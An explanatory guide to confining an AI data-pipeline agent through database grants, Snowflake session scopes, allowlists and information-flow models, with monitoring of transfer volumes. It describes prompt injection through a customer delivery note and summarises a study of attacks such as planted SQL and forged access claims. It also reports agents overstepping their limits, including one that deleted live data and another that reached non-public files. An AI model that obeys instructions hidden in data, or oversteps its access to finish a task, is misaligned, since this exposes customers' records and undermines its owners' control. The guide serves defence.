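# Limiting which data an AI pipeline agent can move, and monitoring how much it moves

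## What does a data-pipeline agent do, and how does data end up in the wrong place?

A data pipeline is a series of steps that reads data from one place, changes its form and writes the result somewhere else. Companies use pipelines to turn raw shop or payroll records into tables that analysts can work with, and to send files to suppliers and partners. Engineers have traditionally written the steps themselves. A data-pipeline agent is an AI system that does this work by issuing its own queries, code or tool calls. It needs permission to read a lot of data and write to several places, and those same permissions let it put data where the owner never meant it to go. Engineers limit that risk by specifying which data the agent may move and monitoring how much it moves.

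### Databases, permissions and accounts

Most of the data is stored in tables, with one row for each record (an order, a customer) and one column for each attribute. A schema is a named group of tables inside a database. *Schemas*, a chapter of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, compares schemas to directories on a disk, except that one schema cannot contain another. A table's full name joins the schema name and the table name with a dot, so crm.customers is the table "customers" in the schema "crm". One connection to a PostgreSQL database lets a user reach every schema in it that they have privileges for.

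A view is a stored query that can be read like a table. It holds no data of its own, so the database runs the query each time someone reads the view, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains. A view in one schema can therefore show rows stored in another.

Large companies usually keep a separate database for analysis, called a data warehouse. Snowflake and Google's BigQuery are two commercial ones (BigQuery calls a schema a "dataset"). Permission terms are much the same everywhere, and Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control* defines them clearly. A privilege is a defined level of access to one object, such as the right to read a particular table. A role is a named bundle of privileges. An administrator grants privileges to a role, then grants the role to users, who may be people or programs. Snowflake refuses access without a grant. Roles can also contain other roles and inherit their privileges,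 which is convenient but is one way a program can end up with more access than anyone remembers giving it.

A program signs in through a service account, which is a login that belongs to the program rather than to a person. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that signs in this way can access everything the account has permission to access. That access isn't limited to what the current task requires.

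Pipelines also exchange data with places outside the database, called endpoints. An endpoint might be a storage bucket, which is a named container for files at a cloud provider, or a web API, which is an address where another organization's software accepts requests. Identifying an endpoint requires both its address and the account that owns it, because anyone can open a bucket at the same cloud provider.

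### Agents that draft pipelines and agents that run them

Some data-pipeline agents write code for people to review, and others run queries themselves. Google offers both kinds. Its BigQuery Data Engineering Agent takes a request in plain language (load the files in this bucket, standardize the dates, remove duplicates, write a clean table) and drafts the pipeline in SQL, the standard language for database queries. The agent's general release was on April 22, 2026, according to *Exploring The Data Engineering Agent* (Bezold and Chandra, 2025), a company blog post that Google has since updated.

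Google Cloud's Data Engineering Agent builds and modifies pipelines before any data moves through them. *Use the Data Engineering Agent to build and modify data pipelines* lists as a limitation that the agent "cannot execute pipelines", so a person must review them and then run or schedule them. In the BigQuery interface, that person can click on each step to see its query before applying the draft. In Dataform, Google's tool for managing pipeline code, the agent edits the workspace files directly, but a person must still run the pipelines.

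An agent that uses Google's BigQuery server for the Model Context Protocol can write and run its own SQL. The protocol is a standard way of offering a language model functions that it can call, and Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists two for running SQL. The function execute_sql_readonly accepts only SELECT, the command that reads data, while execute_sql accepts any statement that BigQuery supports, including those that insert rows, create tables and delete them. An agent with execute_sql can write a query and run it immediately, without anyone having to read it first. Even a SELECT can have side effects. Google warned of this in an earlier version of the documentation, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, when execute_sql still allowed only SELECT. The risk arose if a query invoked remote functions, which are code outside the database.

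An agent that runs its own queries needs limits at run time because it may write a different query every night. A reviewed pipeline also runs under a service account, which should have tight permissions like any other program's, but the pipeline runs only code that someone has approved.

Having a person approve each of those queries is impractical, according to Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a study of attacks that hide instructions in the text an AI system reads. They were considering an agent that answers questions from SQL databases, where requests for approval multiply with the users' questions, the agent's repeated attempts and its calls to the database. They also warned more generally that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Software therefore has to enforce the limits.

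The two designs are easy to combine. Other agents can call the Data Engineering Agent over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. If the calling agent also has access to execute_sql, it could run a draft that no person has read, so the two agents together would need the same limits as any run-time agent.

### A retailer's nightly pipeline

A hypothetical retailer has a database with four schemas: sales, crm (customer records), analytics and hr (staff records). Every night a run-time agent, signed in through its own service account, reads sales.orders and crm.customers, uses them to compute revenue by region, and writes the result to analytics.revenue. It also sends the day's orders to the storage bucket of a partner that plans restocking. The partner needs to know what sold but not who bought it.

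| Source | May go to analytics.revenue | May go to the partner's bucket |
|---|---|---|
| sales.orders | Yes | Yes, about 40,000 rows a night |
| crm.customers (2,000,000 rows) | Yes | Never |
| Any table in hr | Never | Never |

The number of rows in the nightly file varies with trade. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2,000 rows. If the row counts follow a bell curve, the file has between 36,000 and 44,000 rows on about 95 nights in 100.

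The hr schema is easy to protect because the agent has no reason to read it and the retailer can withhold every privilege on it. Customer data is harder to protect. The agent needs to read crm.customers to compute revenue by region, and it needs write access to the partner's bucket to deliver the file. Those same privileges let it copy customer records to the partner's bucket, which is the transfer the retailer most wants to prevent.

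### Four causes of a wrong transfer

Suppose the retailer's logs record the account, time, command text, destination and number of rows for every query and upload. Customer data can reach the wrong place in at least four ways, which leave different traces.

**A mistaken join or destination.** A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, here the customer number. The agent correctly joins orders to customers to look up regions, but then mistakenly sends the joined result to the partner. If it selected every column, the file holds the usual 40,000 or so rows, each now with a customer's name and email address. If it also chose the kind of join that keeps every customer, whether or not they ordered anything that day, the file has at least 2,000,000 rows, which is fifty times the normal volume and 980 standard deviations above it. The agent may also do the join correctly but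 put the bucket's address where analytics.revenue belongs. In all these cases the log entries look normal, because the right account is reading its usual tables at the usual hour. The error is visible in the columns of the query or in the pairing of source and destination, and only sometimes in the row count.

**An agent may exceed its task in order to finish it.** For example, one night the partner's system rejects the file because a region field is empty. The agent's task is to deliver the file, so it searches for regions, finds them in crm.customers and attaches the whole customer record. The log shows a failed upload, a query that lists the available tables, perhaps a refused attempt to read a table in hr, a successful read of data the upload never needed before, and a second upload. The refusals are worth watching because they come before any data has moved.

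Real agents have behaved this way, though the result was not always a data transfer. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how an agent doing routine test work at PocketOS, a software firm, ran into a mismatched credential and used an access token to delete live data. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that an agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026.

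How often this happens is hard to establish. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted incidents in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for Cyera, which sells data-security software and so has an interest in the answer. They collected 7,246 public incident records covering September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, OECD trackers, the security press and practitioners' forums. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage by AI agents, including 188 in which an agent harmed an organization directly with no outside attacker involved.

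The 188 cases are evidence that agents do damage unprovoked, but weak evidence about data transfers. Halamish and Tokarev place only 22 incidents under exposure of data and secrets, against 65 under deletion. Their three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Cyera acknowledges in a shorter edition of *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that its sample leans toward incidents public and dramatic enough for someone to report. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but a file with too many columns may sit in a partner's bucket for months. The figure of 22 is therefore probably too low, as Halamish and Tokarev themselves believe, though nobody can tell from this material by how much.

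A prompt injection is text that an AI system reads as data but follows as if it were an instruction. The orders table has a column for delivery notes, which customers fill in themselves. One customer writes a note asking whatever system processes the order to copy the customer table to a certain web address. The agent's model receives its instructions and the contents of the orders table as text in the same input, so it may mistake the note for an instruction.

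Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a SQL agent's design makes this possible. The agent runs a query, looks at the result and revises the query until it judges the answer sufficient, so each round can bring text from the database back into the model. If the agent can also write and run general-purpose code, an injection may lead it to write code that sends the data to an outside server.

Here too the account is genuine and the SQL is valid. The activity stands out from the nightly task because the agent reads all of crm.customers soon after reading the order notes, then connects to an address the pipeline has never used. The sentence that triggered this appears in the log only if the retailer records what the model read as well as what it ran. A drafting agent can also be exposed, since Google's Data Engineering Agent uses samples from tables to infer how to group data, and a sample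 could include the poisoned cell. But a person reviewing the draft could notice an odd destination.

Data can end up in the wrong place through no fault of the agent if someone steals its credential. A service account can have a private key, a piece of secret data that proves its identity. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that whoever holds the key can sign in to Google directly as that account. A thief who finds the agent's key in a configuration file can therefore bypass the agent and its model, along with any instructions to the agent and filters in its software. Limits that the database attaches to the account still apply.

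The log shows the familiar account name, but with a new network address, an odd hour, a different client program, and no agent task that matches the query. In BigQuery, every query that passes through Google's Model Context Protocol server also automatically carries the label "goog-mcp-server: true". If the retailer's agent always works through that server, a query from its account without the label was sent another way. The label is only a clue, because a thief who knows about it may be able to add it by hand.

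### Naming what may move, counting what does move

The retailer lists which schemas, tables and endpoints the account may use and which sources may feed which destinations, and software blocks everything else before any rows move. A rule that keeps crm.customers out of the partner's bucket works against both a careless join and an injected instruction, provided that the software enforcing it can check both the source and the destination. The list can still permit too much. The partner may receive rows from sales.orders, but a rule that names only the table and the bucket will allow the retailer's entire order history as well as one day's orders.

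A monitor that counts rows would catch the order history at once, because it compares each night's volume with the usual 40,000 rows. It doesn't check what the rows contain, so it would miss the file with a name and an email address in every row, which has a normal row count. Counting bytes as well might expose the extra columns, but a transfer of the right size would still pass if its content were wrong.

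The errors also follow different patterns over time. A gap in a list of permissions lets the same transfer through every night until someone edits the list. A monitor's errors depend on how far the volume of data is from normal. It may raise a false alarm on a busy sale day, yet miss 1,500 customer records sent with the orders on an ordinary night, because 1,500 rows is less than one standard deviation.

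## How is an agent held to named schemas and tables?

The retailer's database allowlist permits the agent to read sales.orders and crm.customers, add rows to analytics.revenue, and do nothing else. The list has no effect until an administrator turns it into permissions that the database engine, the program that executes queries, checks on every query.

### A login with almost no permissions

The agent needs a login that nothing else uses. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security study of AI systems that query databases, reports that many agents lack one. Such an agent connects through a shared account that can read far more than most of its users can. Every query arrives under that account's name, whoever asked for it, so a clerk can ask the agent for a table that the clerk's own login can't open. Sharing a login between pipelines also gives an agent access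 it doesn't need. If the retailer's payroll pipeline used the revenue agent's login, that login would need access to the hr schema, and the revenue agent would have that access too.

Snowflake has a login type for agents, called SERVICE_AGENT. Every session opened with this login automatically counts as an agent's session, according to *Jul 23, 2026* (2026), Snowflake's release note for the feature's general availability. The login also supports workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on, so it doesn't need a long-lived key that someone could steal.

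A new login should start with no permissions, and the administrator then adds each one by name. In Databricks, another commercial data platform, reading a table requires three privileges, which *Unity Catalog permissions model concepts* lists as USE CATALOG on the catalog (a group of schemas), USE SCHEMA on the schema and SELECT on the table. If a table owner mistakenly granted the agent SELECT on a salary table in the hr schema, the agent still couldn't read it without USE SCHEMA on hr. But Databricks gives every user USE CATALOG on the catalog named "main" by default, so it's worth checking what a new login can already do.

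In Snowflake, with a database named "shop", the retailer's list becomes these commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE revenue_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON DATABASE shop TO ROLE revenue_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop.sales TO ROLE revenue_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop.crm TO ROLE revenue_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop.analytics TO ROLE revenue_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE shop.sales.orders TO ROLE revenue_agent;
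GRANT SELECT ON TABLE shop.crm.customers TO ROLE revenue_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON TABLE shop.analytics.revenue TO ROLE revenue_agent;
```

The administrator then grants only this role to the agent's login. The role also needs permission to use computing power, which the commands above leave out. INSERT lets the agent add rows to analytics.revenue but not read, change or delete the rows already there. If a run fails halfway, someone else has to delete the partial result, or the agent needs DELETE as well.

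The retailer's engineers should create the agent's output table, analytics.revenue, themselves. In Databricks, whoever creates a table becomes its owner, so an agent that created the table could grant other accounts access to it.

Suppose the agent is looking for a missing region and queries all of shop.hr.staff. The engine identifies the table, checks the session's roles for a privilege on it, finds none and returns an error without reading any rows. The result is the same if the agent rephrases the query, includes the table in a longer join or is following an injected note, because the engine checks the account and the table, not the reason for the request.

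Engineers can also grant access to a view instead of a table. A view with only the customer number and region would be enough for the revenue report. Views run with their owner's privileges, as Snowflake's *Managing access with inherited grants* notes, so the agent could read the view without any privilege on crm.customers. A careless join could no longer pick up names and email addresses. But a view in analytics that selects from hr.staff would expose staff records to every account that can read the view, even those with no privilege on hr.staff. The retailer has not built the customer view yet, so its agent still reads the whole table.

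Each grant concerns one object, so keeping customer data out of the partner's bucket takes a rule about the source and the destination together.

### Rules in the prompt and proxies in front of the database

An engineer could instead write "never read the hr schema" in the agent's instructions. This takes little effort, but the model must then apply the rule correctly every time. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model denies forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. The retailer's attackers can try often, since anyone can place an order with a delivery note. If each malicious note had an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred notes would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the agent's database account lacked the privilege to read the schema, all hundred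 would fail.

Clear instructions are still worth writing because an agent that has them will usually waste fewer queries on tables it can't read. The refusals that remain in the log then deserve more attention.

A proxy is a program between the agent and the database that inspects each query before passing it on. hoop.dev, which sells one, describes a gateway that holds the database credential instead of the agent, so someone who stole the agent's configuration would not find the credential there. The gateway compares each request with a list of permitted operations and can redact personal data from the results.

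A proxy has to work out which tables a query will touch before the query runs, which is difficult because the text can be ambiguous. A bare name such as "customers" may refer to a table in a different schema depending on a session setting. A stored procedure, which is a program saved in the database and called by name, may assemble a query from fragments while it runs. The engine resolves each name to an actual table before reading from it, so its check doesn't depend on guessing. A proxy also controls only the connections that go through it.

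Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that fixed rules work best at an interface that exposes the right information. A browser agent, for example, acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about individual clicks breaks easily. The database engine is the obvious place to enforce rules about tables. A proxy is a sensible second layer, particularly for hiding credentials, but the grants should be tight enough to restrict the agent without it.

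### Attacks on six data agents

A June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how often limits that depend on the agent fail. They attacked four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent). They used 14 attack techniques with 25 payloads each, 350 in all. Each payload was planted data, an uploaded file or a series of prompts, written to fit a particular database's tables.

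Five of the systems received all 350 payloads. BigQuery's agent received 275, because it supports only SQL and three techniques needed more than SQL. Wang and colleagues then repeated the 350 payloads on DB-GPT with three other language models, bringing the total to 3,075 tests.

Six techniques tried to make the agent act or answer without authorization:

| Attack | Open-source agents, lowest to highest | Databricks | BigQuery |
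|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in data | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| Program code planted in data | 16–68% | 0% | Not tested |
| Rules forgotten in a long session | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
| Forged claims of access | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Protected records rebuilt, attacker choosing each query | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Protected records rebuilt, agent planning the queries | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |

In the long-session attack, a user sends many harmless requests until the results push the rules out of the model's context window, then asks for something the rules forbid. A forged claim is a line in the data that declares wider access than the task has, such as a note on one of the retailer's orders stating that the revenue job has clearance for staff records. The last two attacks combine queries that the rules permit individually but whose answers together reveal a protected record.

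Each of these six attacks counted as a success if it had any unauthorized effect, even one confined to a single answer. On DB-GPT, for example, 40.7% of the 150 tests succeeded. The effect stayed within one answer in 10.7% of the tests, lasted through the session in 18.7%, and reached the isolated container where the agent ran in 11.3%. None of DB-GPT's tests reached the host computer, though some did on each of the other three open-source agents.

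The other eight techniques aimed to produce wrong answers or waste computing. An attack succeeded if the reported figure was within 10% of the attacker's target, or if the request cost more than five times as much as a normal one. Databricks did much worse on these. The two attacks that planted misleading evidence in a source the agent tended to trust each succeeded 80% of the time on Databricks, and 84% and 88% on BigQuery.

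A better model clearly helps, but none of the four that Wang and colleagues tested behind DB-GPT resisted every technique. DB-GPT, DataInterpreter and LAMBDA ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, while DeepAnalyze used its own small model, DeepAnalyze-8B. When the researchers changed DB-GPT's model, the long-session attack succeeded in 12% of tests with Sonnet 4.6, 12% with GPT-5.2, 28% with Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version) and 44% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Forged claims worked in 0% of tests with Sonnet 4.6, 16% with GPT-5.2, 4% with Gemini 3 Flash and 24% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

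The percentages are rough because each technique was tested with 25 payloads, so one success changes the rate by four percentage points. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 25 independent trials about 7% of the time, so Databricks' zeros don't prove it is immune. Some low figures among the open-source agents are also misleading, because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, which left the attack with no database to act on.

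The results also provide little evidence about database permissions. The test data came as SQLite databases, which are ordinary files with no user accounts or grants, so the engine could not have denied the open-source agents access to any table. The two commercial agents were subject to platform permissions, though. Wang and colleagues attribute much of Databricks' resistance to rules that stayed in force throughout the session, because the agent often cited a policy when it refused. That's plausible, but the tests don't separate the effect of those rules from that of the permissions.

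If the agent's account had no grant on the hr schema, a forgotten rule about hr or a forged claim in the data would be harmless, because the database engine checks the account's privileges and ignores such claims. Someone could still rebuild a record from permitted queries.

### Snowflake's ceiling for agents

Many agents run under a person's login and by default have all of that person's permissions. An analyst may be able to change production tables, but an agent helping the analyst with a chart only needs to read two of them. Giving the analyst a second, narrower set of roles for the agent to use is possible but tedious.

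Snowflake's restricted session scope puts a ceiling on the session instead. If U is the set of things the user's roles permit and S is the set of things the scope permits, the agent can do only what is in both:

effective rights = U ∩ S

The scope never grants additional rights. The limit that an administrator sets through a session policy doesn't apply when an analyst types a query without an agent. None of the six systems in Wang and colleagues' study was a Snowflake product, so their results don't show how well this limit works.

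Scopes that administrators set became generally available on September 3, 2026, according to Snowflake's release note *Sep 3, 2026* (2026). A version that users can apply to their own chats in CoCo, Snowflake's assistant, followed on September 14.

The day after the first release, Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, tried restricted session scope on a table of 20 invented orders. Kawabata ran the same SQL through the CoCo agent and in a worksheet, Snowflake's standard query window, with the same user and role. Without a scope, the agent could insert rows into a mock production table. With a scope that allowed writes only in a separate test database, the engine refused the agent's insert but still accepted the one from the worksheet. The error message named the scope, the table and the missing privilege, which would help anyone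 reading the log later.

Kawabata then told CoCo to switch to more powerful roles and approved every confirmation box it displayed. The engine blocked each switch. A further test combined the scope with a masking policy, a rule that changes what a column shows. The agent received email addresses with the part before the @ sign starred out, while the worksheet showed them in full. If the retailer put such a policy on crm.customers, a mistaken join would send the partner masked addresses, but the names would need a separate policy.

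This was one person's test in one account, published by a company that sells Snowflake services. It didn't cover agents with their own SERVICE_AGENT login, as the retailer's agent has. The retailer should repeat the comparison with that login before relying on the result.

A scope for the nightly pipeline could look like this:

```yaml
privilege_scopes:
  allowed_privileges:
    - privileges: [data read]
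      schemas: [shop.sales, shop.crm]
    - privileges: [data write]
      schemas: [shop.analytics]
role_scopes:
  allowed_roles: [REVENUE_AGENT]
  allow_role_switching: false
```

An administrator saves the scope as a named object, refers to it in a session policy and attaches the policy to the agent's login. The engine then denies any operation that the scope doesn't list. The scope covers only database operations. In this example, it doesn't cover the upload of the partner's file, which the agent does with a separate storage credential.

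The "data write" privilege lets the agent insert rows but, as Kawabata found, not create tables. If the agent recreated analytics.revenue each night, it would need the broader "object management" privilege, so adding rows to an existing table is safer.

The scope names schemas, while the grants name tables. Snowflake does have a way to list individual objects by their full names, but the examples in Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* use it only for servers that offer tools to agents. Ordinary grants are a more familiar way to control single tables. The two layers catch different mistakes:

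| The agent tries to read | Do the role's grants allow it? | Does the scope allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales.orders | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A new table in crm | No | Yes | Refused |
| hr.staff, after someone grants it by mistake | Yes | No | Refused |
| A new table in crm, after a grant on all future tables there | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

If an agent's own role is already narrow, the scope adds nothing during a normal nightly run. It helps when someone grants the role access by mistake, as in the third row, because it limits the damage. An agent that uses an analyst's login benefits from the scope every day.

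### Gaps in the ceiling

An administrator can list roles that the agent must not use, but blocking a role doesn't always remove its privileges. Suppose an analyst's main role, store_manager, inherits from hr_reader. If the scope blocks hr_reader, the agent can't switch to it, but the session keeps the hr_reader privileges that store_manager inherits.

Whether the agent can use inherited privileges depends on the rest of the scope. Several of Snowflake's examples allow "data read" across the whole account, so the agent could read hr. The scope above allows reads only in sales and crm, so the agent can't use the inherited privilege on hr. Snowflake's remedy is to block every main role that inherits the unwanted privileges, or to list only the permitted roles.

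A stored procedure can run with its owner's privileges rather than its caller's. If an administrator owns a procedure that copies staff records from hr into analytics, an agent allowed to call it can trigger the copy without any privilege on hr. Snowflake warns of this problem with its ready-made scope SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ_PROGRAM_USAGE, which lets the agent read data and call procedures. The agent can't change data directly under this scope, but it can call a procedure that changes data with its owner's rights. The retailer's scope leaves out "program usage", so the agent can't call any procedures.

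A third gap affects agents that Snowflake doesn't recognize as agents. A session policy's ceiling applies only while an agent is active, which Snowflake determines from how the program connects. Snowflake's *Agent identity* lists the connections that count, including Snowflake's own agents, its managed tool servers, suitably marked sign-in integrations and SERVICE_AGENT logins. A homemade agent that signs in as an ordinary user with a key pair or a personal access token is not on the list, so its session looks like any other program's and it has all the user's rights.

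The retailer avoids this problem with a SERVICE_AGENT login, because every session under that login counts as an agent session. This should include a session that a thief opens with the agent's credential, so the ceiling would limit the thief too.

A session policy set on a single user completely replaces the account-wide policy. If an administrator gives one analyst a policy with a longer log-out time and leaves out the agent scope, no session policy limits what that analyst's agents can access.

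It's also unclear how quickly a tighter scope affects open sessions. Snowflake's main guide says the change applies from the next request, but its *CREATE RESTRICTED SESSION SCOPE* says an active scope can't change during a session. Kawabata advises testing each change in a new conversation. An administrator who narrows a scope in an emergency should therefore also end any open sessions.

### Drawing up the list from past queries

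Writing an allowlist is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that engineers normally decide a program's permissions by looking at its code, but an agent has no fixed code, only a plain-language task that may change with each request. They say that automatically working out the right permissions from a task description is an open research problem. The retailer's case is easier because its agent always has the same task, even though it writes new queries every night.

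A good starting point is the record of what the job has used before. Query history gives the text of past queries. Access history is more useful because it lists the tables and views those queries used, including the tables behind a view, which the query text doesn't show. Lineage records trace which tables feed which others, so an engineer can work backwards from analytics.revenue to its sources.

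Snowflake's query history has a new column for the type of agent that ran each query, according to the release note *Jul 27, 2026* (2026). Access history can also name the agent and any others further up the chain of calls. The query history column is empty for agents that Snowflake doesn't recognize, so filtering on it may miss the agents most in need of an allowlist.

How often a table appears in the records isn't enough to decide whether it belongs on the list. Suppose the records for 90 nights show sales.orders, crm.customers and analytics.revenue every night, and two other tables once each. The agent read sales.returns on the last night of the quarter to deduct refunds, which was legitimate, and it read hr.staff by mistake while looking for a missing region. Someone who knows the business has to decide which tables to allow, and might move the refunds to a separate quarterly job so that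 the nightly agent's list stays short.

A short record also misses rare work, such as the year-end accounts if it covers only ninety nights in spring. The engineers can ask the report's owners about such cases, or leave them off the list and deal with the refusal when it comes. For a revenue report, a late result is usually easier to repair than an unauthorized read.

Once the list is ready, the team can run the pipeline under the new login for a few weeks, with the old job as a fallback, and examine each refused request before adding anything to the list.

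### How the list goes out of date

The retailer will keep adding tables. If the grants name individual tables, the agent can't read a new one until someone approves it. Approving each table takes work, so administrators may be tempted to grant access to a whole schema instead. In Databricks, a privilege on a schema also covers every table added to it later. Snowflake offers this as an option called "inherited grants".

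Suppose the retailer uses an inherited grant for all tables in crm. The customer service team later creates crm.complaints, which includes remarks about customers' health. The agent can read the new table that night, although nobody decided to give it access. Moving or copying an existing table into crm has the same effect.

If the administrator revokes access to crm.complaints alone, Snowflake accepts the command without an error, but the agent keeps its access through the grant on the schema because inherited grants don't allow exceptions. To remove that access, the administrator has to replace the schema grant with separate grants for each permitted table, or move that table to another schema.

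An access review may also miss the problem, because some review tools read Snowflake's Information Schema, a set of views that describe the database. Until an account adopts Snowflake's 2026_07 behavior change bundle, those views leave out tables that a role can reach only through an inherited grant. A review that relies on them would wrongly report that the agent has no access to crm.complaints. The SHOW GRANTS command, which lists permissions, does include inherited grants.

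A middle option is a one-time grant on all the tables in a schema, which covers the tables that exist at the time but none created later. The retailer doesn't have to type out each table's name, and it doesn't give access to future tables it hasn't seen. But the grant will include any table the agent shouldn't reach if the person who checked the schema missed it.

Temporary exceptions gradually widen an agent's scope. Suppose the revenue job fails one night because it needs a table of store openings in hr. The engineer on duty widens the scope, adds a grant and restarts the job, intending to undo both changes in the morning. Kawabata demonstrated that a single ALTER statement in Snowflake can add to an existing scope. The documented structure of a scope has no field for an end date, so the exception stays until someone removes it. After a few such nights, the scope includes tables the job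 no longer needs.

One way to prevent this is to keep the approved scope and grants in a reviewed file and restore them from it every morning. Snowflake's CREATE OR ALTER command replaces a scope's whole definition, which would erase anything the engineer added overnight. The grants need a script that revokes any not listed in the file. If the exception is necessary, the engineer has to propose adding it to the file, where a second person will see it.

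The retailer can also look for permissions the agent no longer uses. If the job hasn't read a table for a year, the agent's access to it is a candidate for removal, unless someone needs the table for the annual accounts.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A blocklist instead lets the agent read everything except the schemas on the list, which for the retailer might be hr alone. Such a list takes one line to write and rarely interrupts legitimate work. It also covers new tables in hr if the platform applies the denial to the whole schema, as Databricks can.

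A blocklist doesn't cover anything the administrators didn't think of. If the retailer adds a schema called "legal" next year, the agent can read it from the first day unless someone remembers to block it. An allowlist would keep the agent out until someone added the schema. Snowflake's list of blocked roles has a related problem because it matches exact names. A custom role that inherits an administrator's privileges gets past it unless someone lists that role too.

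The argument against allowlists is mostly practical. When they block a request overnight, people make hasty exceptions. An analyst exploring unfamiliar data may also need tables that nobody could have predicted. For an exploratory agent, a blocklist with masked columns may be a reasonable compromise, because an allowlist would soon grow to include almost every table.

The retailer's nightly agent has a fixed job and needs only three tables, so an allowlist is easy to maintain. If the platform supports denials, the administrator can also explicitly deny the agent access to hr. The denial changes nothing as long as the grants are right, but it shows the next person who edits them that the agent isn't supposed to have that access.

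## How can a rule forbid moving data from one schema to another?

The retailer's agent can read two tables, sales.orders and crm.customers, and write to two places, analytics.revenue and the partner's bucket. That makes four possible movements, and the retailer wants only three of them. An administrator who tries to stop customer data from reaching the bucket by removing one permission gets these results:

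| Permission removed | Does it keep customer data out of the bucket? | Permitted movements it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| Read sales.orders | No | Orders to revenue, orders to the bucket |
| Read crm.customers | Yes | Customers to revenue |
| Add rows to analytics.revenue | No | Orders to revenue, customers to revenue |
| Upload to the bucket | Yes | Orders to the bucket |

A login can move data from every source it can read to every destination it can write to. Removing its read access to the source or its write access to the destination would block a forbidden movement, but either change would also break the pipeline. With two sources and two destinations, a single login can make four movements, two, one or none, but never three, so these permissions can't block just one of the four.

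A flow rule specifies both the source and the destination. For example, it can forbid moving data from crm.customers to the partner's bucket. Databases have no standard command for such rules, but the theory behind them is about fifty years old.

### Levels, classes and walls

The best-known early rule comes from the Bell-LaPadula model, which researchers at Mitre developed for the US Air Force. Every file has a security level, and a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the level of everything it is reading. This rule, called the star property, keeps a program from copying secret text into an unclassified file.

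Suppose the retailer marks crm.customers and analytics.revenue as confidential, and sales.orders and the bucket as shareable. An agent that has crm.customers open for reading can't write to the bucket. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) simplified the check by giving each program a current level. The program may read at or below that level and append at or above it. The nightly job would need a confidential session for the revenue report and a shareable one for the partner's file.

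Bell also allowed exemptions for trustworthy programs, but only after someone had shown that the program wouldn't leak data in the way the rule prevents. A short, fixed export script might pass that test, but an agent that writes new queries every night and reads customers' delivery notes would not.

Levels put all data in a single order, which doesn't suit every company. An auditor may need staff records but not orders, while the partner needs orders but not staff records. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) replaced the single order with a more general structure. Denning criticized existing access controls for governing immediate access to objects while ignoring the paths that a set of access rights opens between them, which is the retailer's problem.

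In Denning's model, every object has a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. A value computed from objects with classes A₁ to Aₙ may go to an object with class B only if:

A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

The classes can be sets of properties. The symbol ⊕ then means the union of two sets, and the arrow means that the destination's set contains everything in the source's set. In Denning's example, a combination of medical and financial information may flow only into objects marked for both. The retailer could use these classes:

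| Object | Class |
|---|---|
| sales.orders | {sales} |
| crm.customers | {crm} |
| analytics.revenue | {sales, crm} |
| Partner's bucket | {sales} |

The three permitted movements pass. Copying customers to the bucket fails because {sales} doesn't contain crm. A join of orders and customers has the class {sales, crm}, so it can't go to the bucket either.

Denning also required that A → C be allowed whenever A → B and B → C are. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on A → C by moving the data through B. The retailer therefore can't let analytics.revenue into the bucket while keeping crm.customers out, which is awkward when the partner asks for regional totals.

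The model also shows why one login isn't enough. Suppose each login has a clearance, and can read only objects whose class may flow into that clearance and write only to objects whose class the clearance may flow into. The agent's clearance must then contain crm to read crm.customers, but must contain nothing except sales to write to the bucket. No set satisfies both conditions, but the agent can do all the permitted work using two logins with the clearances {sales, crm} and {sales}.

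Clearances also stop what Denning called implicit flows, in which a program reveals something through its choice of action. If an agent uploads a file only when a certain person is in crm.customers, the upload tells the partner that the person is in that table, even if the file contains only orders. An agent whose login can't read crm.customers can't check for that person before deciding whether to upload.

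Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), based access on what a person has already read. In their example, a market analyst who advises companies may start with any oil company, but after reading that company's confidential data, the analyst can't open a competitor's. Banks are in a separate "conflict of interest class", so the analyst can still choose one bank.

The retailer could put crm.customers and the partner's bucket in one conflict class. A session that had accessed either one would then be unable to access the other. Brewer and Nash proved that the minimum number of users needed to access every dataset is the number of datasets in the largest conflict class, which here is two.

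They also warned against applying the wall separately to each program a person runs, because the person could then reach both sides by using different programs. The same loophole exists if an agent's two sessions share a conversation, a memory file or a scratch table.

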